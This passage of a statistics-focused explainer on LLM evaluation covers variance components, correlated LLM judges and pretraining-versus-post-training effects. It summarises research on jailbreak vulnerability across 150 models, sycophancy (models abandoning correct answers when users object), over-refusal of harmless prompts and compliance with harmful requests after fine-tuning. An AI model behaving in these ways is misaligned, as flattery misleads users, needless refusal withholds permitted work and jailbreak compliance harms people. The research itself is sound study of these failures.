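The 3.29 comes from the form of the equation, so it is the same for every dataset. If models answered more consistently from run to run, it would stay at 3.29 and the other components would grow. *Intracluster correlation coefficients in the Greater Mekong Subregion for sample size calculations* (2020), a paper on malaria trials, cites a warning that the method suits only outcomes that could come from an underlying continuous variable. Refusal plausibly meets this condition, since it could come from a continuous tendency to refuse.

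Equal shifts on the latent scale can have very different effects on the refusal rate.

| Shift | Starting at 50% | Starting at 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 logit | 27% | 1.8% |
| +1 logit | 73% | 11.9% |

Suppose half of all judges shift the log-odds of a refusal label up by one logit, half shift them down by one, and nothing else varies. The judge variance component is then 1, so the judges' share on the latent scale is 1/(1 + 3.29), or 23%, whether the refusal rate starts at 50% or 4.7%. Their share of the variance in the actual labels depends on the starting rate. If it is 50%, each judge's refusal rate is 0.23 from the mean, which gives a variance of 0.053. A yes-or-no label with a mean of 0.5 has a total variance of 0.25, so the judges account for 21%. If the starting rate is 4.7%, the same calculation gives only 4%. Two studies of the same judges and answers could therefore report judge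 shares of 23% and 4% because one used the latent scale and the other used the labels.

*The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) approximates the share on the observed scale by replacing 3.29 with 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the rate. The replacement is 4 at a rate of 50% and about 22 at 4.7%. In the judge example this gives 20% and 4%, close to the exact figures. In the paper's simulated example on beetle color, where the rate is near 50%, one source's share is 22.6% with 3.29 and 19.5% with the replacement.

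The choice of scale matters for planning as well as reporting. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* (2016) warns against using the latent-scale share directly to calculate sample sizes, because it does not describe the correlation between the observed outcomes. A D study of average refusal rates needs variance components on the scale of those rates.

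The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. In the four-model grid, switching from recipe 1 to recipe 2 lowered refusal by 20 points on base model A and 40 points on B. In logits, the drops are 1.35 and 1.79, which are proportionally much closer. Switching from percentage points to logits lowers the interaction's share from 7% to 1.4% and raises post-training's from 64% to 69%, while the base model's stays near 30%. Researchers who report that post-training affects base models unequally should therefore state which scale they used.

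Rates near 0% or 100% also make models harder to tell apart. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for a test's reliability for models at a particular level, which depends on the sum of p(1 − p) over the items, where p is the model's probability of refusing an item. Suppose that p is the same for all 100 items in a test and that models typically differ by one logit. Reliability is then 0.96 for a model that refuses 50% of the time and 0.78 for one that refuses 4.7% of the time. At 99% it is about zero, so a small share for the target model may only mean that the test was too easy.

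Two tests with the same average score can have different shares. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of work by Keller and colleagues, compares two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent when they repeated a question about simple tables than when they repeated one about logical fallacies, but their results varied more from one table question to another.

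### Related models and judges

Mixed models usually treat the sampled levels as independent draws from a larger population. Judges may share training data or a developer, and target models may share an ancestor. If each pair of n judges has errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping.

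*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two answers and included a safety dataset. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping.

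| Study | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, general data | 5 models × 2 prompt styles | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety data | Same 10 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety data | GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.60 | 1.4 |

Some errors coincide because certain items are hard for every judge. Kohli simulated judges that shared this difficulty but otherwise made errors independently. The shared difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that fully independent judges would achieve. Grouping items more finely by difficulty raised the figure to 13.5%.

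Choosing judges from different model families gives limited protection against shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a gap of only about 0.05 between same-family and cross-family pairs, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found that correlations were higher within families than across them on one dataset, but lower on another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used the internal activations of 15 open models to infer whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

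Shared ancestry has a clearer effect when models are closely related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against about 13% for random guessing. Sharing a developer was associated with 7 points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 8 points more. On a second leaderboard, two related Llama models agreed on 97% of their joint errors. But two models from different companies, with no publicly stated relationship, agreed on 99.9%, so an analyst cannot always tell from public information which models are related.

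A new training seed does not create an independent judge either. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different seeds, and their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge was equivalent to adding only 0.11 of an independent judge.

These studies compare errors item by item, so their correlations do not show directly how similar judges are in average strictness. If strictness is also correlated, the estimated judge component will be too small. Suppose the true component is 64 and the correlation in strictness between any two judges is 0.5. The variance among the sampled judges will then average only 32, because the analysis counts their shared strictness as part of the overall average μ.

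The same applies to base models trained on similar web text and to distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. If model B learned partly from model A's answers, comparing the two would understate how much independently developed base models differ. None of these studies isolates the effect of distillation.

An analyst can add a family term, such as `(1 | family/judge)`, but this requires several families with several judges each. In Kohli's panel, only OpenAI and Meta supplied two judges, so the analyst would have to estimate the variation within families from two pairs. A family term also doesn't account for similarities between judges from different developers.

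### Bootstraps, priors and refits

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data with replacement, repeating the analysis on each and measuring how much the results vary. The analyst has to resample the unit to which the conclusion should generalize. Hossain and colleagues show how using the wrong unit can distort a related significance test. Ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of answers. One test treated the 1,000 votes as independent, while another treated each pair as one observation. In 28% of their resampled panels on one dataset, the difference between the two systems was significant only in the test that treated votes as independent.

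Kohli estimates that the nine judges are worth 2.07 to 2.31 independent votes (95% interval). The interval is narrow because Kohli resampled 1,000 items. Resampling shows how the result might change with other items but keeps the same judges. As Kohli notes, the interval therefore leaves out uncertainty from the choice of judges.

Resampling judges is the right method for generalizing to other judges, but it works poorly when a study has few of them. Three judges can be drawn with replacement in 27 ways. Only six of those draws contain all three judges, and three contain the same judge three times, which makes the judge component zero. No draw can include a judge stricter than the strictest one in the study. Resampling base models has a similar problem, since with two base models, half of the draws contain only one of them.

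Bayesian priors can rule out implausible values, such as the variance of 4.136 in the tutorial. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting Bayesian mixed models to evaluation data. The software uses partial pooling, which combines each group's results with information from similar groups. The paper reports stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but stability can come from the prior as well as the data.

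Suppose an evaluator knows exactly how strict three judges are, and their strictness has a standard deviation of 8 points. If the evaluator uses a half-normal prior (a bell curve cut off at zero) with a scale of 10 points, the 95% interval for the standard deviation among judges in general is about 4 to 20 points. With a scale of 30 points, the interval is about 5 to 43. The data constrain the lower end, but the upper end depends heavily on the prior.

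A share needs its own interval because every component appears in the total. The analyst can calculate the share in each bootstrap sample or posterior draw and report the middle 95% of the results. These intervals still depend on the method when there are few levels. *Universal inference for variance components* (2025) compares several methods on measurements by three operators. All the methods gave fairly wide intervals for the variation between operators, but only one interval included zero.

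Refitting the statistical model without one level, such as one judge, shows whether the result depends on that level. In an earlier example, one judge's refusal rates were 12 points below average and the other three judges' were 4 points above. Removing the unusual judge reduces the judge component from 64 to zero. Kohli's result was less fragile, since leaving out any one of the nine judges changed the equivalent number by at most 0.13. When the estimate stays stable, no single judge is responsible for it, but a different kind of judge could still behave differently. The check doesn't work for base models when there are only two, because removing one leaves no variation to estimate.

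The analyst can also treat a source with few levels as fixed and limit the claim to the levels tested. With four prompts and one run in the tutorial, treating the three models as fixed raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the result then applies only to those models. The same choice arises for items. Keller and colleagues distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the population of similar questions. The intervals are larger for the population, and some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the population.

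## How can the effect of pretraining be separated from that of post-training?

Comparing released assistants cannot separate the two effects, because each developer usually applies its own post-training to its own base models. Meta's Llama assistants differ from Alibaba's Qwen assistants in pretraining data, architecture and post-training. Comparing them is like comparing only A1 and B2 in the four-model grid.

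Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open assistants and found that refusal behavior was more stable within model families than across them. On one benchmark, Llama-2-7B wrongly refused 6.6% of harmless prompts and Llama-3.1-8B 8.6%, while Qwen models of several generations refused few. They take this stability as a sign that post-training shapes safety behavior more than architecture does. But developers also reuse pretraining data and methods from one generation to the next, so the same stability would appear if pretraining were responsible. Testing more assistants from the same developers would not separate the two effects, because each assistant would still combine its developer's pretraining with the same developer's post-training.

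### Comparing a base model with its own assistant

Some developers publish the base model along with the assistant they made from it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three such models before and after post-training. One test measured agreement with a user's stated opinions, and another measured flattering or evasive advice.

| Sycophancy score (%) | Opinions, base | Opinions, assistant | Advice, base | Advice, assistant |
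|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.7 | 41.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 93.5 | 52.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 93.5 | 47.5 | 74.0 |

Post-training raised every score on opinions by 20 to 22 points, but the finished assistants differ by less than 2 points. That leaves almost no variance among the assistants to attribute to either pretraining or post-training.

OLMo 3 scored 5.4 points higher than Tülu 3 on advice as a base model and 12.8 points higher as an assistant. Crediting 5.4 points of the final gap to the base models and the other 7.4 to post-training assumes that each post-training recipe would have added the same number of points to the other base model. Nobody can check that without training those combinations. Part of the change may also come from the test, because the base models received plain question-and-answer prompts instead of a chat format, and only their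 coherent answers counted.

Comparing two models post-trained independently from the same base model is more informative. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's own assistant and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3, both post-trained from Llama-3.1-8B. After each model answered a question correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer. Meta's assistant switched nearly every time, even on the questions where it was most certain. The Tülu 3 versions switched between a third and three quarters of the time, depending on the training stage. Because the base model is the same, the difference must come from post-training, including any chance variation between training runs.

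In the same study, post-training made models in three families other than Llama give much more weight to a professor's or user's claim in the prompt, but neither Llama recipe did so. Yao and colleagues attribute such differences to the recipe. However, the two Llama recipes differed and still gave similar results on the same base model, so the base model may also matter. Trying both recipes on a second base model would test this.

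### Designs that can separate them

| Design | Variance it identifies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Swap post-training data between base models | Base model, post-training data and their interaction | One post-training run for each combination |
| Repeat post-training with new seeds | Chance variation in post-training | One more post-training run per seed |
| Repeat pretraining with new seeds | Chance variation in pretraining; with several data recipes, also the recipe | One full pretraining run per seed |
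| Fork one pretraining run | The effect of the data after the fork | Part of a pretraining run per branch, plus post-training |

Swapping post-training recipes between base models A and B fills in the missing combinations, but it doesn't show which features of the base models matter. If A and B differ in architecture, size and corpus, the share attributed to the base model includes the effects of all three. With only one training run per combination, the estimated interaction between base model and post-training also includes chance variation between runs.

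Repeating post-training with new seeds measures that chance variation, which can be large. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned seven chat models on five harmless datasets with three seeds each, then measured how often each resulting model complied with harmful requests. Compliance rates for runs that differed only in the seed were a median of 5 points apart and up to 26. Each run used only 1,600 examples, which made more than a hundred runs practical. However, developers had already post-trained all seven chat models, so differences between them still combine the effects of pretraining and that earlier post-training.

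Repeating pretraining with a new seed takes far more compute than repeating post-training, so researchers use very small models or public collections of repeated runs. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 tiny models on statements about the positions of cities and then fine-tuned each on a new geometry task. The models had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error, but their accuracy on new combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of them with 14 seeds each. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except in borderline models. The effects of a pretraining seed can therefore survive fine-tuning, though results on a geometry task are little evidence of how large those effects are for refusal. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026),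 in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, applied the design to 150 safety-trained models.

Forking a pretraining run saves money because the branches share most of it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gave such branches identical post-training with three seeds. A fork can't show how much two independent pretraining runs would differ.

A related design changes the pretraining corpus and keeps post-training the same. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model pretrained with extra text about well-behaved AI systems gave misaligned answers 9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for a model pretrained on the ordinary corpus. Post-training cannot explain that gap, but attributing it to the extra text rather than to chance requires several pretraining runs per corpus, or a good estimate of how much results vary between such runs.

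### Cross-tuning OLMo and T5

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They call this method cross-tuning. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and assistants, while Flan collects more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Training each combination with three seeds produced 12 models. By their figures, a run on four GPUs took 5 days for OLMo and 10 for T5, or about 360 GPU-days for all 12.

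They measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of testing equipment to assign to a new procedure. In a second version of the prompt, they first asked whether the share should be above 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means that the model shows the human bias, and a score near zero means no consistent effect.

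They chose OLMo and T5 because the developers' own fine-tuned versions showed opposite biases. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the OLMo version scored −0.32 and the T5 version 0.50. Swapping the instruction datasets should swap the biases if the data caused this contrast, but each base model should keep its own pattern if pretraining caused it.

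Bias scores varied with the random seed used in training. For OLMo trained on Tulu-2, the three seeds gave negativity bias scores of −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10, while accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU stayed at 0.45 or 0.46. Scores averaged over seeds partly matched those of the developers' versions, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues listed each model's 32 scores as a bias vector and measured the distances between the vectors. They then grouped the models by base model or by instruction data and asked which grouping fit better. One measure of fit is the silhouette score. If *a* is a model's average distance to the others in its own group and *b* its average distance to those in the other group, its silhouette is

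(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for a grouping is the average over all models. It is 1 for tight groups that are far apart and about 0 for groups that overlap completely.

| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 bias scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By an algorithm that looks for two clusters | 0.104 | 0.052 |

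Grouping the models by base model beat at least 95% of random regroupings on both sets of scores, while grouping them by instruction data did so only on the scenario scores. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases and that instruction tuning only modifies them.

They repeated the analysis on six models that other teams had made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B using Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when they grouped the models by base model and 0.014 when they grouped them by instruction data.

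### Does pretraining dominate?

A silhouette score of 0.104 is low, since it means that a model's bias vector was only about 10% closer to those of models with the same base than to the rest. The score isn't a share of variance. Itzhak and colleagues don't report variance components, but they publish each model's score on each bias, which is enough to calculate the shares. The shares in the table come from applying the method of the four-model grid to each bias, with seeds as an additional source of variance, and pooling the 32 results.

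| Source | Share of squared distances | Expected from seeds alone | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 7% | 13% |
| Instruction data | 13% | 7% | 6% |
| Interaction | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| Seed | 56% | | 77% |

The correction works like the subtraction of mean squares for the ten models and four judges. For each bias, the 12 models have 11 degrees of freedom, eight for the seeds and one for each of the other three sources. The seeds' 56% is therefore 7% per degree of freedom, and each of the other rows would contain that much by chance.

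The base model accounts for about twice as much of the variation between individual models as the instruction data does, which supports Itzhak and colleagues' ranking of the two. But most of the variation comes from the fine-tuning seed and any noise in the test. The base model's lead also depends partly on two biases that Itzhak and colleagues added because OLMo and T5 had shown opposite patterns on them. Without those two biases, the corrected shares are about 9.5% for the base model and 7% for the instruction data.

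The result comes from only two base models, so it is weak evidence about base models in general. OLMo and T5 are also unusually different. T5 has a separate component for reading the input, which OLMo and most current assistants lack, and the two differ in size and training corpus. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike, so the second comparison partly addresses this concern. But it confounds base model with fine-tuning team, because one team fine-tuned all three Mistral models and two other teams fine-tuned the three Llama models.

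The training method may also have made the effect of pretraining look larger than it is. Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Cao and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same three datasets. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA and 53% to 84% after full fine-tuning. If bias scores behave similarly, LoRA would understate the effect of instruction data. However, the six Llama 2 and Mistral models had full fine-tuning and still grouped by base model, which is evidence against this explanation.

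The largest gap is between cognitive biases and safety behavior, because developers choose post-training data specifically to change what a model refuses, whereas neither Tulu-2 nor Flan was designed to change how a model responds to anchoring. Post-training could easily account for a larger share of refusal behavior than of cognitive biases.

### Swaps that measure values, refusal and sycophancy

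In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models on two datasets and asked them 550 questions about contested topics such as immigration. The models' opinions largely followed the fine-tuning data. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 points. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised it by 1 point and made supportive answers more common.

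In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four base models on the same requests but varied the example answers to the harmful requests. The answers contained a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", an explanation of the harm, or both. The table shows how often two of the models complied with XSTest's harmless requests.

| Compliance (%) | Refusal only | Explanation only | Both |
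|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 71 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 56 | 75 | 49 |

When the variance is divided as in the four-model grid, the training answers account for 91%, the base model for 8% and their interaction for 1%. On jailbreak-style requests, using each model's average over four benchmarks, the shares are 76%, 9% and 14%. Each combination has only one result, so the interaction again includes chance variation. These models were also trained with a form of low-rank fine-tuning, so low-rank fine-tuning does not always hide the effect of post-training data. On plainly harmful requests, all six models complied at most 6% of the time, which left little variance to divide.

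In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) changed the data used in preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. They measured sycophancy as how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. OLMo 3's own preference data raised its rate from 12% to 32%. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly with its own data but more than doubled with OLMo 3's. The same data therefore increased sycophancy in two models with different bases.

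In another test, Blank and colleagues used pairs in which a large, sycophantic model wrote every preferred answer and a small, less sycophantic model wrote every rejected answer. Training OLMo 3 on these pairs produced a rate of 35%, and training it with the preferences reversed produced a rate of 0.6%. Post-training data can therefore change this behavior widely while the base model stays the same. The preference-data swap covered only part of post-training, since each model kept its own earlier fine-tuning, and it did not include the fourth combination, OLMo 3 with Tülu 3's original preference data.

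Kim and Kim designed their training answers to contrast, which increases post-training's share. A laboratory choosing between two similar post-training recipes might find that the base model matters more. None of the swaps repeated pretraining, so they cannot show whether a base model's effect comes from its data recipe or from chance in the pretraining run.

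## How much of a model's weakness to jailbreaks comes from its pretraining run?

Cross-tuning could not separate the effect of a data recipe from chance differences between pretraining runs. To separate them, Chang and colleagues studied jailbreaks using models from several pretraining runs on each of several data recipes, all given the same post-training. They found that the pretraining run strongly affects which jailbreaks succeed. The data recipe has little effect on which ones succeed, but it may have the largest effect on how often they succeed overall.

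### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

Chang and colleagues started from public base models from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model three times on each of 25 data recipes. The recipes are well-known text collections, such as C4 and FineWeb, and variants of them with different filtering, deduplication or mixing. The three runs on a recipe differ only in the seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Average accuracy on ten ordinary benchmarks typically varies by only 0.6 points across these runs.

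Chang and colleagues post-trained each of the 75 base models twice, which gave 150 target models. They used the public Tülu 3 method, which consists of supervised fine-tuning on about 866,000 examples, 110,800 of them about safety, followed by preference optimization. The two runs for each base model used different seeds, which changed only the order of the examples. Post-training one model took about 30 GPU-hours, while a pretraining run on the same hardware took about 745.

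Each model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for about 9.6 million answers in total. The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, labeled whether each answer was a refusal. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that the judge did not label as refusals.

These data can show both which jailbreaks succeed on a model and how often they succeed, and two models can differ in one but not the other. If only the first 50 of 100 prompts succeed on one model and only the last 50 succeed on another, both models have an average vulnerability of 50%, but no jailbreak works on both. On two other models, the same prompts might succeed in the same order of difficulty, but each prompt might succeed 10 percentage points more often on one model than on the other.

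### Spearman's correction for sampling noise

Chang and colleagues measured whether two models give in to the same prompts by correlating the models' vulnerabilities across prompts. They estimated each model's vulnerability to a prompt from only 20 answers, so if the true value is 50%, the estimate is typically off by 11 percentage points. Even two identical models would therefore have a correlation below 1.

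The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this problem in 1904. Each measured vulnerability is the true value plus noise. If the noise in one model's results is independent of the noise in the other's, it does not change how the two sets of results vary together, but it does increase the variance of each. A model's reliability ρ is the share of its measured variance that is real. The measured correlation is then too small by a factor of √(ρ₁ρ₂), so

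corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Chang and colleagues estimated a model's reliability by splitting its 20 answers per prompt into two sets of ten and correlating the results. If the correlation between the halves is h, the reliability of all 20 answers is 2h/(1 + h), which is higher than h because more answers give a more precise measurement. For example, a correlation of 0.89 gives a reliability of 0.94.

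In twelve models trained on one data recipe, the reliabilities ranged from 0.935 to 0.953. The measured correlations averaged 0.930 between models from the same pretraining run and 0.767 between models from different runs. Dividing both by 0.945 to correct for imperfect reliability gives 0.984 and 0.811.

Chang and colleagues also tested the correction on models that should be nearly identical. They post-trained the same base models again with the same seeds, changing only how the GPUs divided the work. The correlation between the old and new versions was 0.945 before the correction and 0.9999 after it.

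### Which jailbreaks succeed

The average corrected correlations for the full set of 150 models are as follows.

| What the two models share | Pairs | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run, but not post-training seed | 75 | 0.984 |
| Data recipe, but not pretraining run | 300 | 0.811 |
| Neither data recipe nor pretraining run | 10,800 | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173 (95% interval 0.167 to 0.179). Changing the data recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.032 (0.024 to 0.043). The three kinds of pair had the same order in all 25 recipes. These results contradict the prediction Chang and colleagues made before the experiment, that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run.

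Even models with different recipes have a correlation of 0.779, because all the models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and give in to the strongest jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues removed some of this common pattern from the 1,212 prompts that combine one of 91 jailbreak templates with one of 300 harmful requests. They estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse for a given model, then subtracted both effects. The remaining interaction between template and request had a correlation of 0.946 for models from the same run, 0.421 for different runs on the same recipe and 0.365 for different recipes.

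The differences are large enough to affect practical testing. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on a second model in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same recipe. Chang and colleagues also used the pattern of vulnerabilities to trace a model's origin. With one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference, they matched all 75 remaining models to the correct run. For models from an unseen run, they matched only 24 of 50 to the correct data recipe.

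One recipe had a much larger effect than the others. It keeps only the 3% of documents in a web corpus that a classifier rates as most educational. Its models correlate at only 0.647 with models from other recipes, compared with 0.794 between its own runs. The average effect of choosing a different recipe is therefore small partly because the recipes are similar. Most are variants of a few text collections, and Magnusson and colleagues chose them to cover common ways of preparing data. *Alignment Pretraining* made a much more targeted change by adding text about well-behaved AI systems.

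### Checks against human labels

Models from the same pretraining run often write nearly identical answers, so a judge that mislabels one answer is likely to mislabel the other. Spearman's correction cannot remove these shared errors. To check whether they explained the result, two authors labeled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's labels.

With the human labels, the correlation was 0.635 for models from the same run and 0.479 for models from different runs. These correlations are lower than the main ones because they use three answers per prompt and are not corrected for noise. The difference between same-run and different-run models is 0.156 (0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 when the judge labeled the same answers. Judge errors therefore do not fully explain the effect of the pretraining run, although they may exaggerate it.

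The judge's errors have a much larger effect on average vulnerability. In an audit of about 400 answers from the full set of models, the judge labeled 55% as non-refusals, while human annotators labeled only 30%. The judge found 98% of the true non-refusals, but only 53% of its non-refusal labels were correct. To adjust for this, Chang and colleagues multiplied the judge's non-refusal rate for each source of prompts by the share of those labels that were correct. This lowered the average vulnerability from 52.8% to 27.8% (23.0% to 32.4%).

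The adjustment barely affects the correlations, since multiplying all of a model's vulnerabilities by the same number does not change which prompts are most successful. It assumes that the judge makes similar errors for every recipe, but the audit had only about 16 answers per recipe, too few to check this.

### How often jailbreaks succeed

For the second question, Chang and colleagues averaged each model's vulnerability over all the jailbreak prompts and divided the variance of these averages among three nested sources. The shares below use the rates adjusted for judge errors.

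| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model within recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The recipe has the largest estimated share, but the intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain. Much of that share comes from a single recipe, the one with the most educational documents. Its models had an average vulnerability of 66.4% under the judge, compared with 57.6% for the next highest recipe. Recalculating from the published recipe averages without it lowers the recipe's share from 51% to about 28%, using the judge's unadjusted rates and assuming the variance within recipes stays the same. The base model would then have the largest share, at about 45%.

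The shares also depend on the judge and the prompts. With a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the recipe accounts for 23%, the base model for 49% and the post-training seed for 28%. On harmless prompts, which the models should answer, the recipe accounts for 12%, the base model for 72% and the seed for 16%. How often these models refuse harmless requests therefore depends much more on the pretraining run than on the recipe. This is the clearest of the results about average rates, because the base model's interval (50% to 89%) lies entirely above the recipe's (0% to 30%).

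### Why the two answers differ

A change that affects all prompts equally does not alter a correlation. If a data recipe makes a model 5 points more vulnerable to every prompt, its average vulnerability rises by 5 points, but its correlation with other models stays the same. A pretraining run can instead make a model more vulnerable to some prompts and less vulnerable to others, which lowers the correlation but largely cancels out in the average.

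Converting the correlations into approximate shares of variance lets us compare the two effects. A corrected correlation of 0.779 means that about 78% of the real variation across prompts is common to all the models. The other 0.221 differs between models, with 0.032 due to the recipe, 0.173 to the pretraining run and 0.016 to the post-training seed. The last column of the table converts each of these three parts into percentage points, using the spread of vulnerabilities across prompts in the twelve models from one recipe.

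| Source | Share of differences in which prompts succeed | Typical effect on the average | Typical additional effect on one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 14% | 3.5 points | 6 points |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 2.7 points | 14 points |
| Post-training seed | 7% | 2.1 points | 4 points |

All the figures in points use the judge's unadjusted rates, and those in the last column are rough. They show that a new pretraining run changes a model's vulnerability to a single prompt much more than its average vulnerability across prompts. An auditor who tests only one model may therefore get a reasonable idea of how vulnerable other runs of the same recipe would be overall, but a misleading list of the jailbreaks that would work on them.

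### Repeating a pretraining run from the same seed

The three public runs on each recipe have different seeds, so the seed itself might determine which jailbreaks succeed. To test this, Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the original seed, data and code. A repeat does not reproduce the original model exactly, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In a short test, models with identical starting weights differed after one training step. By the end of a full run, the first repeat's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

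Models built on these repeats and on the original run had an average correlation of 0.844 (0.835 to 0.853). For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 between models from the same run, so using the same seed made models only slightly more alike. On harmless prompts, models from same-seed runs were slightly less alike than models from different-seed runs (0.819 compared with 0.851).

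Chang and colleagues also trained two base models that each combined the starting weights of one public run with the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only the starting weights, 0.822 between models that shared only the data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither. These comparisons involve very few pretraining runs, and their intervals reflect only uncertainty about the prompts. Still, they suggest that a model's particular weaknesses come from the whole course of its pretraining run. A laboratory that loses a model's weights should not expect to recreate the same weaknesses by retraining from the same seed.

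### Comparing data recipes with one model each

A developer choosing the safer of two data recipes might train one model on each and compare them. Chang and colleagues simulated this choice by drawing one model from each recipe and checking whether the two ranked in the same order as their recipes' six-model averages. The order was reversed in 23.4% of all comparisons and in 14.8% of those between recipes whose averages differed by at least 2 points. The true error rates may be somewhat higher, because each average includes the model it is compared with.

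Reversals are common because a single model is an imprecise measure of its recipe. With n base models per recipe and m post-training seeds for each, the standard error of the recipe's average vulnerability is

√(σ²(base)/n + σ²(seed)/(nm))

The standard deviation is about 2.7 points across base models and 2.1 across post-training seeds. An estimate from one model therefore has a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between a recipe and the average recipe.

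| Base models | Post-training seeds for each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |

Adding post-training seeds to a single base model reduces the standard error much less than adding base models, because the average still includes that base model's own deviation. Even an unlimited number of seeds could not bring the standard error below 2.7 points. Getting it down to 1 point with one seed per base model would take about 12 pretraining runs per recipe, which few developers would pay for just to compare recipes.

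### Smaller models and a single model family

Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on one data recipe with smaller models.

| Parameters | Same run | Different runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 |

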